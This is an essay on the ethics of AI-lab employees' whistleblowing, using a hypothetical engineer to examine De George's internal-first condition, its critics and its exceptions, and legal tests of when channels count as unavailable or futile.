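# When internal reporting channels at AI labs count as exhausted

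## What does it mean to exhaust internal channels at an AI lab?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organisation by a current or former member to a person or body that may be able to stop it. Ethical accounts of whistleblowing usually include an internal-first condition, under which an employee should raise a concern inside the organisation before taking it outside. Internal channels count as exhausted, and the condition no longer rules out external disclosure, when the employee has used them without adequate result or could not reasonably be required to use them. This now matters in practice at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their employees may learn of a danger well before anyone else does, and the people who would receive their reports may be the ones who chose to accept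 the danger.

### Internal and external reports

Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, describes a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing in her work and reports it to end a harmful policy. She can report to someone inside the organisation, to the authorities that supervise it, or to the public through the media. Boot thinks going to the public raises the most ethical questions. An internal channel is any person or body inside the company, including the board, to whom an employee can report a concern. An external report is a disclosure to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public.

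Writers disagree about whether a report inside the company is whistleblowing. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) defines the term broadly enough to include a call to the company hotline. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* calls the same act "internal reporting". Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines whistleblowing more narrowly, as reporting only to someone the employee has no authority to contact, inside or outside the company. By that standard, an engineer who fills in the compliance form is not a whistleblower, but one who writes privately to a director, bypassing everyone in between, may be. The internal-first condition depends only on whether the concern has left the company, whichever definition is used.

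### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George gave the condition its best-known form. He offered a rule of thumb for when engineers and other workers in large corporations may go public about an unsafe product, and when they must. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording, which comes to this:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has made her concern known to her superiors (internal reporting).
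3. If her immediate superiors do not satisfy her, she has exhausted the channels within the corporation, including the board of directors (internal reporting).
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

An employee who meets conditions 1 to 3 may go public, and has a duty to if she meets all five. Summaries sometimes blur this difference. Ethics Sage, for example, lists all five as conditions of permission, which would leave an employee no right to go public until she could document her case.

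TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* presents engineering students with a later, softer wording of condition 3. It allows an employee to stop before reaching the top if she has used as many internal procedures as is reasonable, given the danger to others and to herself. Anyone could check the older version of the condition by going down a list of channels, but the newer one requires the employee to make a judgement about each channel, which other people can dispute.

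De George was writing about disclosure to the public. A confidential report to a regulator exposes a company to less harm, and some employers do not require staff to report internally first. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) strongly encourages staff to use internal channels but lets them report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. The internal-first condition therefore applies most strongly to an employee who is considering going to a journalist or speaking publicly.

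### The ladder of channels

Labs differ in their channels, but a large one will typically have most of these, running roughly from the bottom of the company to the top:

1. The manager can correct a problem within the team or take it to the people preparing a launch, but can rarely stop the launch alone.
2. The safety team, whose researchers test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, can run or repeat a test and advise for or against release.
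3. Human resources can act on how colleagues treat one another, including retaliation (harm done to someone because she raised a concern), while the compliance department can investigate a breach of law or company policy and decide who else should see a report.
4. The hotline, a telephone line or web form that usually accepts anonymous messages, decides nothing itself and only carries reports to the department that runs it.
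5. An internal safety committee of senior staff can judge whether the safeguards on a model are sufficient and recommend that the company's leadership release it or hold it back.
6. The board of directors can order a delay, commission an outside inquiry or replace the chief executive.
7. A nonprofit parent or a trust, where one sits above the board, can usually choose some or all of the directors but does not manage launches. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent and Anthropic has a trust.

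Some labs offer far fewer reporting channels than others. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed labs on who could receive a report. One answer listed only the human resources department and direct disclosure to a public authority. Another listed those two as well as the board or one of its committees, the chief compliance or risk officer, the legal department and an independent third party.

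An employee also cannot always escalate a concern herself. At OpenAI, someone who feels that normal discussions have not addressed a safety concern can take it to Compliance or to the hotline, which Compliance manages. Compliance consults experts on the subject and then decides whether to escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (the company's internal safety committee) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy does not set out a route to the nonprofit parent. De George's condition 3 assumes that an employee can reach the board, but if Compliance does not escalate her concern, she may have used every formal channel open to her without the directors hearing about it.

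### Four situations behind one word

People call internal channels "exhausted" in four situations: the employee used a channel and received an inadequate answer, used one and received no answer, had good reason not to use an existing channel, or had no channel to use.

A hypothetical engineer, Ruth, works at a lab that has published a safety framework, a document describing how it will keep its models from causing catastrophes. In it, the lab promises to test every model before launch for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A week before a launch, Ruth looks for the results and finds none for the final version of the model. She concludes that the lab skipped the test. Her belief is reasonable, meaning a fair-minded person with her information could hold it, but it could be wrong. Colleagues may have tested a nearly identical earlier version, or stored the results where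 she has no access.

Ruth asks Compliance whether the test took place, and Compliance replies that the right people made the launch decision, which doesn't answer her question. OpenAI's review of a safety concern can end this way. The review is meant to establish whether the right decision-makers had sufficient information, and Compliance may close it on finding that they are handling the matter as a business or policy decision. Ruth would have an adequate answer if Compliance gave her the test results or a reasoned explanation of why the results for the earlier version still hold, even if she would have preferred a delay.

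Now suppose Ruth writes to the hotline and hears nothing except an automatic receipt. Silence is harder to interpret than a refusal because someone may still be investigating, so she needs some idea of how long to wait. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days, but its policy sets no such time frames for safety concerns. A skipped test could count as either, since the policy lists noncompliance with the company's safety framework as an example of a safety concern and intentional violation of its testing rules as an example of misconduct. California's 2025 act on frontier AI now adds minimum requirements. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and brief the board every quarter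 on the reports and the responses. Ruth has only a week before the launch, so a monthly update could come three weeks after it.

In another version of the story, the channel exists but Ruth cannot reasonably use it. Perhaps only three people had access to the test records, so even an anonymous message would point to her. Or perhaps the executive who cancelled the test also chairs the safety committee. The committee would then be a captured channel, meaning that the people the concern is about, or people who share their interest in dismissing it, control its decisions. Because Ruth hasn't used the channel, she has no bad answer or unanswered message to show anyone. She is predicting what would happen if she tried, and whoever judges her conduct afterwards will want to know what she based that prediction on.

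There may also be no channel. A young lab might have neither a hotline nor a safety committee. A channel can also exist but be closed to some of the people who work for the lab. Frontier companies often rely on contractors to probe their models for dangers, as LawAI notes, and the California act does not protect these contractors. If Ruth were a contractor and her lab's hotline took reports only from employees, she would have no hotline. The lack of a channel is the easiest of the claims to establish, provided that she has looked for one, since the company may have a channel she has never heard of.

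All of this can be true at once, at different levels of the reporting chain. Ruth's manager may brush her off, the hotline may not reply, the executive she suspects may run the safety committee, and the board may have no address staff can write to. If she then said she had exhausted the internal channels, she would be making several claims, each needing its own evidence. Even if all of them were true, they would show only that she had met De George's conditions 2 and 3, and she would still have to show that the harm was serious.

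### Why AI labs strain the condition

De George developed his rule from the case of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. An outside engineer with doubts about the company could buy a Pinto and crash it. Dangers inside an AI lab are rarely as easy to check, and it is often unclear whether they break any rule.

Much of what employees fear is legal. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), an open letter from 13 current and former employees of AI labs, objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) made the point with a hypothetical lab. The lab's own tests show that a new model, with a little manipulation by the user, will plan and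 carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the results in public and launches the model. Bullock and Arnold considered it "highly uncertain" whether this would be illegal. A compliance department could therefore truthfully tell a worried employee that it had found no breach, even though the danger remained.

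The California act, known as SB 53, has narrowed this gap since it took effect in January 2026. It requires major developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a lab that skips a test it promised there, as Ruth's did, may be breaking the law. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it launched a coding model that the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk. Part of the gap remains because the act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, and LawAI reads it as excluding cyberattacks that a human directs. The case that Bullock and Arnold imagined would probably fall outside the act on both counts, unless the lab had also broken a promise in its framework.

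When no rule applies, it is hard to tell wrongdoing from a difference of opinion. Nadler and Schulman, in *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector*, ask anyone considering a leak to decide first whether the conduct is actual wrongdoing or whether they only disagree with a policy. An employee who thinks a model needed another month of testing may not know which is true in her case. This also makes the company's reply hard to judge, since "we considered this and disagree" is a fair response to a difference of opinion but a poor one to a report of misconduct.

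The evidence is also technical and confidential. Bullock and Arnold observe that the people who helped to build a model are often the only ones able to recognise its risks. That is a reason to report internally first, since a colleague can look at Ruth's missing results and quickly tell her if she has misread the log. It also makes condition 4 very hard to meet, because the documents that might convince an impartial observer are company secrets and few observers could interpret them. Hilton and colleagues complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

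Outsiders who receive a report have little to check it against, especially when the model is not yet public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, but its readers could not try the models themselves. Public authorities are not much better placed. According to LawAI, the California agencies that receive reports under the new act still need access to experts who can assess them, and the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken.

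The people best able to judge a concern mostly work for the company that has an interest in dismissing it. Hilton and colleagues still accepted the internal-first condition, agreeing that employees should begin with an anonymous process once an adequate one existed. That process, they wrote, should send concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation together. Until a company had one, its employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

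## Why should an employee report inside first?

The internal-first condition presupposes that something is wrong with going straight outside. Boot notes that people often see whistleblowing as needing justification, which suggests that it is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. In early accounts of whistleblowing, around 1980, philosophers identified different wrongs, so they had different reasons for wanting employees to report inside first.

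### Bok, Bowie and De George

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) describes whistleblowers as people who raise an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuse that threatens the public. She finds dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation in whistleblowing. The whistleblower dissents by publicly contradicting people with authority over her, so she ought to be sure of her facts. She breaches loyalty because she acts against her own colleagues without having authority over them. She also accuses particular people of negligence, and they may be innocent. Bok bases the requirement to report inside first mainly on loyalty. Because the whistleblower owes something to her colleagues, she should try quieter remedies before going public, unless they would be useless or too slow.

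Norman Bowie's 1982 textbook *Business Ethics* also starts from the idea that employees have a prima facie duty of loyalty to their employer, meaning one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. His conditions for justified whistleblowing include exhausting internal channels first, except in special circumstances.

De George relied less on loyalty. In *Speaking Truth to Power?*, Jing (2023) classes De George's theory as a form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, because the theory rests on a general principle against harm. In his textbook *Business Ethics*, De George argued that telling a superior is the most direct and usually the quickest way to get a danger fixed. He thought that most firms do not want to injure their customers, and that even an unscrupulous firm wants to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. A firm that hears about the problem first can correct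 it with less harm to itself, and loyalty also supports giving it that chance.

De George's rule, in the wording that Lee reproduces, is that engineers may go public "if" they have met the three conditions, not "only if" they have. An employee who skips a channel is therefore not necessarily acting wrongly, though she can't rely on the rule to justify going public. Teachers of engineering ethics still usually present the rule as a requirement. TU Delft, for instance, tells students that engineers should try to resolve the matter internally before they are allowed to make it public.

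### Loyalty to the employer

The loyalty argument assumes that employees can owe loyalty to their employer. The philosopher Ronald Duska denied that they can owe it to a company. *Loyalty in business?* (2002) sets out his argument that people owe loyalty only in relationships that call on them to make sacrifices and expect nothing in return, and that employment does not call for this. If Duska is right, an employee who goes to a newspaper has not betrayed the company. *Loyalty in business?* disputes his conclusion. The condition's defenders can also appeal to loyalty to colleagues, since Ruth, the engineer who could not find her lab's weapons test, may well owe something to the people she works beside. That would be a reason to speak to them before speaking to a journalist, but not much of a reason to go on to a board of directors she has never met.

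Other writers doubt that loyalty and whistleblowing conflict. *Whistleblowing and employee loyalty* (1992) questions the usual view that an employee's duty to her employer competes with her duty to the public. An employee who stops her company from doing wrong may be serving its real interests. *Whistleblowing in a changing legal climate*, which concerns British law, treats an internal report as an act of trust and loyalty, and suggests that an external one may come from loyalty to the wider society. On this view, a loyal employee would still normally tell her employer first, because the employer can't fix a problem it doesn't know about. But she would have no reason to keep reporting internally once it was clear that the employer didn't want to hear about the problem.

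Loyalty can also keep people from reporting to anyone. *The Sound of Silence* (2016), a white paper from Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, describes experiments by Dungan, Waytz and Young in which people prompted to value fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than people prompted to value loyalty. When the researchers asked people about times they had kept silent, loyalty was their main concern. A company that appeals to loyalty to keep concerns inside may therefore hear fewer of them. The loyalty argument holds only if managers treat reports as help and employees know this.

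### The chance to correct a mistake

An employee may be wrong, and finding that out inside the company does much less harm. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that internal disclosures can correct misunderstandings as well as wrongdoing, without the financial and reputational risks of going public. Ruth's colleagues could quickly clear up a misreading. If she asks a journalist where the test results are, the lab may have to deny in public that it skipped a biological weapons test, and some readers will not believe the denial. Bok's point about accusation applies here too, since the people who ran the test ought to have a chance to answer before the public hears that they did not run it.

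This argument does not depend on Ruth owing the company anything, so Duska's objection does not apply to it. It does depend on someone inside knowing the answer and giving it to her in a form she can check. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) considers whether a board that advises an AI company on ethics could act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Employees would have to trust the board and know that it was committed to protecting them, and at least one member would need relevant expertise. Even a board Ruth trusted could not tell her whether she had misread a test log if none of its members could read one.

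The argument supports consulting someone competent more clearly than it supports exhausting every channel. If the head of testing looks at Ruth's evidence and agrees that the test is missing, more senior managers are unlikely to find a mistake in the same evidence. But they might have information that the head of testing lacks, such as that an outside laboratory ran the test under a confidential contract. Ruth has a reason to go higher if she thinks something like that is possible.

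### Less harm and a quicker repair

The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* presents De George's steps as a way to minimise harm to everyone with a stake in the outcome. A public accusation can lead to people losing their jobs when they had no part in the wrongdoing, and it can frighten customers who were never in danger. Fixing the problem internally avoids this. Whether reporting inside first does the least harm depends on how likely the internal report is to work and whether an external report would still work later.

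The case for reporting inside first depends heavily on the delay, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the danger will do 1,000 units of harm if nobody stops it. A public report would do 50 units of harm to the company and its staff and has an even chance of averting the danger, so going straight to the public has an expected harm of 50 + (0.5 × 1,000), or 550. An internal report does only 5 units of harm and has a 30 percent chance of working. If it fails, Ruth can still go public, and we assume the delay hasn't lowered her even chance of success. Starting inside has an expected harm of 5 + (0.7 × 550), or 390, so she should do it even though the internal report will probably fail.

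Now suppose that the launch goes ahead while Ruth waits for a reply, and that a public report after the launch has only a 10 percent chance of averting the danger. The expected harm of reporting inside first rises to 5 + (0.7 × 950), or 670, which is worse than going straight to the public. The company is as likely to listen as before, but the later public report is less likely to work. The least-harm argument therefore depends on the organisation either answering before the damage is done or delaying the launch while it looks into the concern.

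De George's point about speed is often right. Ruth's manager might get the missing test run tomorrow, while a careful journalist could spend weeks checking her story. But the person who receives the report must be able and willing to act on it. The Employment Law Group, a law firm that acts for whistleblowers, cites a case against the drug company GSK. The whistleblower's lawyers called GSK's internal investigation one of the most expensive in history, because management ignored the evidence of misconduct it produced. The firm accepts that employees can have an ethical duty to report inside first, but says that the duty "evaporates" when the company has no effective and adequate way of handling reports. The firm has an obvious interest in saying so, but De George's reasoning supports a similar conclusion, because he expected internal reporting to work on the assumption that companies would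 want to fix their products.

### Legitimate secrets

Sometimes the evidence for a sound concern should stay secret. An employee might have a record of the exact questions that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Publishing it would prove her point, but it would also give the method to anyone who wanted it. An internal report lets people who already have access to the record deal with the problem. Similarly, researchers who find a security flaw in software often tell the maker first and publish once it has had time to fix the flaw.

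This reason holds only if keeping the material secret protects something besides the reputations of the people who made the decision. That is true of a record of dangerous questions, but probably not of an email in which an executive cancels the weapons test. The person who receives the report inside must also have clearance to see the material, or the employee can't explain her concern.

The need for secrecy is a better argument against publicity than against reporting outside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients of disclosures, with established channels for sending them securely. If Ruth can reach an official who will keep the record safe, secrecy gives her no strong reason to prefer her own board, though it is still a good reason to keep the method out of the newspapers, whatever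 the board does.

### Loyal to the mission, opposed to the management

The loyalty argument changes at a company that has promised to put something above profit. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, states that the company's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Suppose Ruth's lab has a similar charter, she joined because of it, and she believes the executives are now breaking it to beat a competitor to market. She would then oppose the management out of loyalty to the mission.

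Duska's objection is weaker here. A mission can justify sacrifices that ordinary employment can't, and people do turn down better-paid work for one, although an engineer whose shares in the lab have made her rich has also been rewarded financially. Bowie's account fits the case well because his definition of whistleblowing covers activities that run counter to the institution's defined purpose, as well as those that harm outsiders or violate their rights. Under that definition, Ruth could blow the whistle on her lab for abandoning its charter even before anyone had come to harm.

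Ruth thinks the executives have abandoned the mission, so loyalty to it gives her little reason to defer to them. But it does give her a reason to approach whoever is responsible for protecting the mission, such as the board, a nonprofit parent or a trust. If those people are independent of the executives and she can reach them, someone who cares about the charter should want them to have a chance to enforce it. If the executives control them, or they refuse to hear from staff, loyalty to the mission is no longer a reason to report internally.

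But the executives may believe that they are the loyal ones. The chief executive could argue in good faith that the mission requires the launch, because a less careful company will otherwise lead the field, and that a damaging leak would only help that company. Ruth could answer that the founders wrote the charter to prevent exactly this launch. A promise to benefit humanity is too general to settle the matter, so Ruth could be loyal and still misread the charter. She needs someone to check her reasoning as well as her facts. The executives can also use the mission to ask for more silence than an ordinary company would dare to.

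### The critics

Gene James accepted that employees should usually try inside first, but thought De George's conditions were too strict. In *Whistleblowing: Its Nature and Justification* (1980), he objected that serious wrongs need not cause physical harm, and that an employee's superiors may be taking part in the wrong she wants to report. In *The Morality of Whistleblowing* (2015), W. Michael Hoffman and Mark Schwartz also found De George's conditions too demanding. These objections still leave a presumption in favour of reporting inside first, which the facts of a particular case can override.

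In 1996, Michael Davis proposed deriving the duty to blow the whistle "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm," as quoted by Oxford University Press. He argued that a theory about preventing harm does not fit what whistleblowers do. Many reveal wrongs that do no obvious harm, and many fail to prevent any harm. Most also suffer heavily for speaking out, although a duty to prevent harm to others is usually thought to apply only when it requires little sacrifice. On Davis's theory, an employee must speak out when she justifiably and correctly believes that her organisation is doing serious wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows.

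Davis's conditions do not include a separate requirement to exhaust internal channels. An internal report still matters, because it may end the wrong. If Ruth built the software that the lab uses to certify its models as safe, and her complaint leads the lab to run the missing test, her work no longer contributes to a false certificate. If the complaint goes nowhere, her work still contributes to one, and she helps to deceive the public for every further month she spends appealing to other managers. De George could object to that delay only if it made the harm more likely. Davis's theory gives less guidance to an employee from another department who finds out about the missing test by accident. She has contributed nothing to the wrong, so complicity can't explain why she should report it, and the theory leaves open whether she may.

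George Brenkert's 2010 theory is based on integrity. He thinks that people whose position gives them knowledge of a significant wrong have a responsibility to report it to those who might correct it. How they act on that responsibility depends on their other commitments too, since a person of integrity has to hold all of her values together. Brenkert's principle favours reporting internally when someone inside can correct the wrong, but it gives no reason to try a manager who can't just because he is next in line. Deciding whether internal channels are exhausted then becomes part of choosing the right recipient. An employee with children to support might also reasonably stop sooner than one with savings and another job offer, which makes a single rule for all employees hard to justify.

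In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola divide theories into two families. "Extrema Ratio" views treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience and a last resort, while "Deontic" views treat it as an ordinary duty, part of how members of an organisation answer to one another and correct its failures. In their earlier book, *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, they argue that whistleblowing is a duty as an organisational practice, but that individual dissent is not a duty, though it may be praiseworthy.

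On this account, Ruth is doing her job when she asks where the results are. Internal reporting is a stricter duty than it was for De George, who made it a step on the way to going public. But the people she asks also have a duty to account for what they did. If they refuse, the practice that made internal reporting her duty has broken down, and it would be odd to insist that she keep up her side alone. She need not then go to the press. Ceva and Mokrosinska (2020) extend the duty to account for one's actions across institutions as well as within them, and question the popular image of the news media as uniquely suitable recipients of reports. She could therefore go to a regulator next.

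Jing objects that this account is too idealistic. It assumes that organisations are already transparent and work well, and that wrongdoing is an isolated event, so it fits badly where secrecy is normal and wrongdoing is systematic. Jing has intelligence agencies in mind, but the objection partly applies to an AI lab that keeps its unreleased models secret from most of its own staff. Ruth can't take part in a practice of mutual accountability if nobody will tell her who made the decision.

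Brian Martin, who writes on the suppression of dissent, rejects the official approach to whistleblowing altogether. He argues that the protection promised to whistleblowers often fails, and that workers would do better to learn how to challenge abuses themselves, especially by leaking anonymously in the public interest. His position implies no duty to report inside first. Doing so may also deprive an employee of the safest way to report outside, because if she complains under her own name and later leaks the same information, the company will suspect her first.

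### The case for keeping the condition

The best defence of the condition rests on the number of people who might go public, rather than on loyalty. Suppose that a launch is safe, that 100 employees know something about it, and that each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If everyone who reached that conclusion went to a journalist, most such launches would cause a public alarm. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the member who most overestimates the value of acting.

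Real employees talk to each other, so their mistakes are not independent, and many who are worried never speak up. The true figure would therefore be lower, perhaps much lower. But even a modest number of false alarms is enough to justify reporting inside first, because having a competent colleague check the evidence takes little effort and will catch many of them. The employee's sincerity can't replace this check, because an employee who is mistaken feels as sure as one who is right. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, likewise defends keeping whistleblowing disclosures as a last resort, against the proposal to make them a common way of holding officials to account.

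This defence supports a strong presumption in favour of reporting inside first, but not a duty to try every channel at every company, because a captured channel stops true alarms along with false ones. Before going public, Ruth should put her evidence to someone inside who understands it and did not make the decision she is questioning, if she can reach such a person in time and without serious danger to herself. If that person agrees with her but lacks the power to act, she should also try someone who has it, which at a lab may mean the board. She does not have to go through everyone in between. De George's third condition requires more, and the extra steps need a separate reason, such as a real prospect that the next person up knows something the last one did not.

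## When may an employee skip an internal channel?

De George's third condition, as Lee reproduces it, covers "the channels available within the corporation" but does not define which channels count as available. Other writers recognise a few exceptions that let an employee skip a channel, and some whistleblower laws contain versions of them. Each exception applies only to a particular channel, so an employee with good reason not to tell her manager may still have to write to the board.

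### The recognised exceptions

Under the futility exception, an employee need not try a channel when she has good reason to believe it would not work. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), the philosopher Candice Delmas applies this exception to people who leak classified information. She thinks they should generally try lawful routes first, unless they have reason to think those would be "useless or counterproductive", and that they bear the burden of justification. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, reported to a superior that the Iraqi police had detained 15 people for printing "anti-Iraqi" literature, and he told her to drop it. Delmas counts this as a good-faith attempt. By her account, Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), made no attempt. She defends him by pointing to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had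 complained about domestic surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. Drake later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act.

If Delmas is right, an employee can learn that a channel is futile from what happened to other people, but only if their cases resemble hers. Drake was prosecuted after he had gone to the press, so his case is weaker evidence about what happens to people who only complain internally, although Delmas adds that the government also harassed NSA staff who had kept to lawful channels. If Compliance at Ruth's lab has closed three reports of skipped tests without looking at the logs, she has good evidence about how it would treat a fourth. Three mishandled complaints about bullying would be much weaker evidence about how it would treat a report of skipped tests.

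An employee can most easily show that internal reporting is futile when the complaint is about the person who would decide it. *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors* (Hersh, 2001) reports Bok's warning that an "open door" policy can be a trap if the people behind the door planned the abuse, because the employee gets no help and the wrongdoers find out what she knows. Under this exception, an employee need not report to the executive who cancelled the weapons test, and probably not to anyone who has to do what he says. The exception can't cover everyone who had a part in the launch, because that could be most of a lab's senior staff, and no internal channel would be left.

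Urgency excuses an employee from using channels that are too slow. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because cold weather could stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. Chapman University's *The Whistle Blowers* (2013) describes how managers overruled him. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch and all seven people aboard died. Boisjoly had no time to try one channel after another, but a newspaper could hardly have stopped the launch overnight either. Urgency is a reason to go outside only when someone outside can act sooner. Ruth has a week, so she could save time without leaving anyone out by writing to Compliance, the head of testing and a director on the same day and telling them when she needs an answer.

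Reporting internally can also warn people who might destroy the evidence. An EBSCO reference entry recommends internal channels except when using them would give the employer a chance to cover up the misconduct, or when the whistleblower or someone else is in immediate danger. If Ruth asks the executive about the missing results, he could have someone create a backdated file, but that is mainly a reason not to ask him. A lawyer or auditor inside the company might be able to freeze the test records before he hears about the complaint. The risk to the evidence counts against reporting internally at all only if the company has no such person, or if that person would tell him before freezing them.

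The threat of retaliation matters partly because people are not usually morally required to ruin themselves. *How to design an AI ethics board* gives the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. It would be unfair to expect the engineer to raise the flaw with the research lead again. Retaliation can also stop the warning, because a lab that fires Ruth can close her account the same afternoon, and she then loses access to the records that any regulator or journalist would ask about. But companies also retaliate against people who report externally, and an anonymous hotline may well expose her less than going to a newspaper. Fear is therefore a reason to skip an internal channel only if using it would expose her more than the alternative would.

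Finally, a lab may offer no adequate channel, for example if its hotline is closed to contractors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that protecting contractors and other third parties may require developers to set up additional reporting channels, at a cost. A lab that chooses not to pay for them has little basis for blaming a contractor for not using them. The failure of one channel can also be evidence that another would fail. A legal scholar quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives priority to internal reporting, but thinks that going outside becomes reasonable once the internal process is "nonresponsive". If Compliance runs both the hotline and its own inbox, an employee whose hotline report got no response has some reason to expect no response from the inbox.

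### Dead ends, opacity and obstruction

Courts have had to define such exceptions more exactly, because a person who wrongly skips a step may lose the right to sue. The US Supreme Court did this for prisoners in *Ross v. Blake* (2016, reproduced by FindLaw). Federal law bars prisoners from suing over prison conditions until they have exhausted "such administrative remedies as are available". In 2007, a guard in a Maryland prison punched an inmate, Shaidon Blake, several times in the face while another guard, Michael Ross, held him. Blake told a senior officer, and the prison system's internal investigators condemned the guard who threw the punches after a year-long investigation. When Blake sued both guards, Ross objected that Blake had never filed a grievance with the warden. Blake had believed that the investigation took the place of a grievance.

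An appeals court excused him because his mistake was reasonable. The Supreme Court rejected that excuse, on the ground that Congress had made exhaustion mandatory, but it held that a prisoner need only exhaust remedies that are available. It described three ways in which a remedy can exist on paper and still be unavailable:

1. The procedure is a dead end, because the officers in charge are "unable or consistently unwilling to provide any relief".
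2. The procedure is so opaque that no ordinary prisoner could work out how to use it.
3. Officials thwart prisoners who try to use it, through scheming, misrepresentation or intimidation.

Blake had some evidence that his procedure was a dead end. Maryland's wardens routinely dismissed grievances that the investigators were already looking into, and some wardens had a rubber stamp made for doing so. But a few prisoners had appealed the dismissal to a higher office and received a ruling on the substance of their complaints. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether a remedy had been available to Blake.

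Criminal Legal News' *Ross v. Blake The Gist* (2016) raises the question of how proving a dead end differs from proving futility, which courts had repeatedly refused to accept as an excuse. The most natural answer is that a prisoner proves a dead end by showing a pattern in how officers treat complaints generally, for example with a large number of stamped dismissals, whereas a claim of futility may be only a prediction about his own complaint. The same year, a federal appeals court applied the opacity test in *Williams v. Correction Officer Priatno*. Williams said that he had given his grievance to an officer who never filed it. The rules did not explain how to appeal an unfiled grievance, and the court held that the procedure was too confusing to count as available.

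Ruth can ask similar questions about her own lab. Its safety committee would be a dead end if it could neither delay a launch nor order a test, or if it had heard many objections and never acted on one. A committee that sometimes orders more testing is not a dead end, even if it has never stopped a launch, because a test is what Ruth wants. The board has the power to act, so it is more likely to fail by being opaque. Staff may know that the directors oversee safety but not how to reach them.

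Confusing rules alone would not excuse Ruth. The Court thought that a prisoner who can read the rules in more than one way should err on the side of exhaustion. If Ruth can't tell whether her lab classes a skipped test as a safety concern or as misconduct, she should report it as both. But her managers would be thwarting her if they threatened to dismiss her for writing to a director, or falsely told her that the board already had her report.

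The analogy fails in two ways. The Court relied on a statute when it refused to excuse reasonable mistakes, but no such statute settles whether Ruth acted wrongly. If she reasonably but mistakenly believed that the hotline was closed to her, we might regret that she did not use it, but it would be harsh to blame her. Blake was also seeking money for an assault that was already over, so he had time to wait for an answer, unlike someone trying to stop a launch.

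The case for skipping is also weaker because an excuse that would let a prisoner bypass a grievance process and go to court may not justify an employee's leak to the press. Even if the prisoner was wrong to skip the process, a judge hears both sides before anyone is penalized. An employee who wrongly skips a channel may go to a newspaper instead, and the damage to the company and her colleagues then begins at once.

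### Which directors could judge the complaint fairly?

A board that handles most complaints well may still be unable to judge one about its own chief executive. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, has a legal test for a similar problem. A shareholder who believes that insiders have harmed a company can sue on its behalf, but normally has to ask the board to bring the suit first. Courts excuse this request, called a demand, when making it would be futile.

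The current test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). In 2016 Facebook's board approved a change to its shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. It had spent more than $20 million on its defence, and it also paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then sued to recover the money for the company, without first making a demand on the board. It argued that most of the directors were too beholden to Zuckerberg to consider a demand fairly.

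The court held that judges should ask whether each director received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability. If at least half of the directors meet at least one of these conditions, the shareholder need not make a demand.

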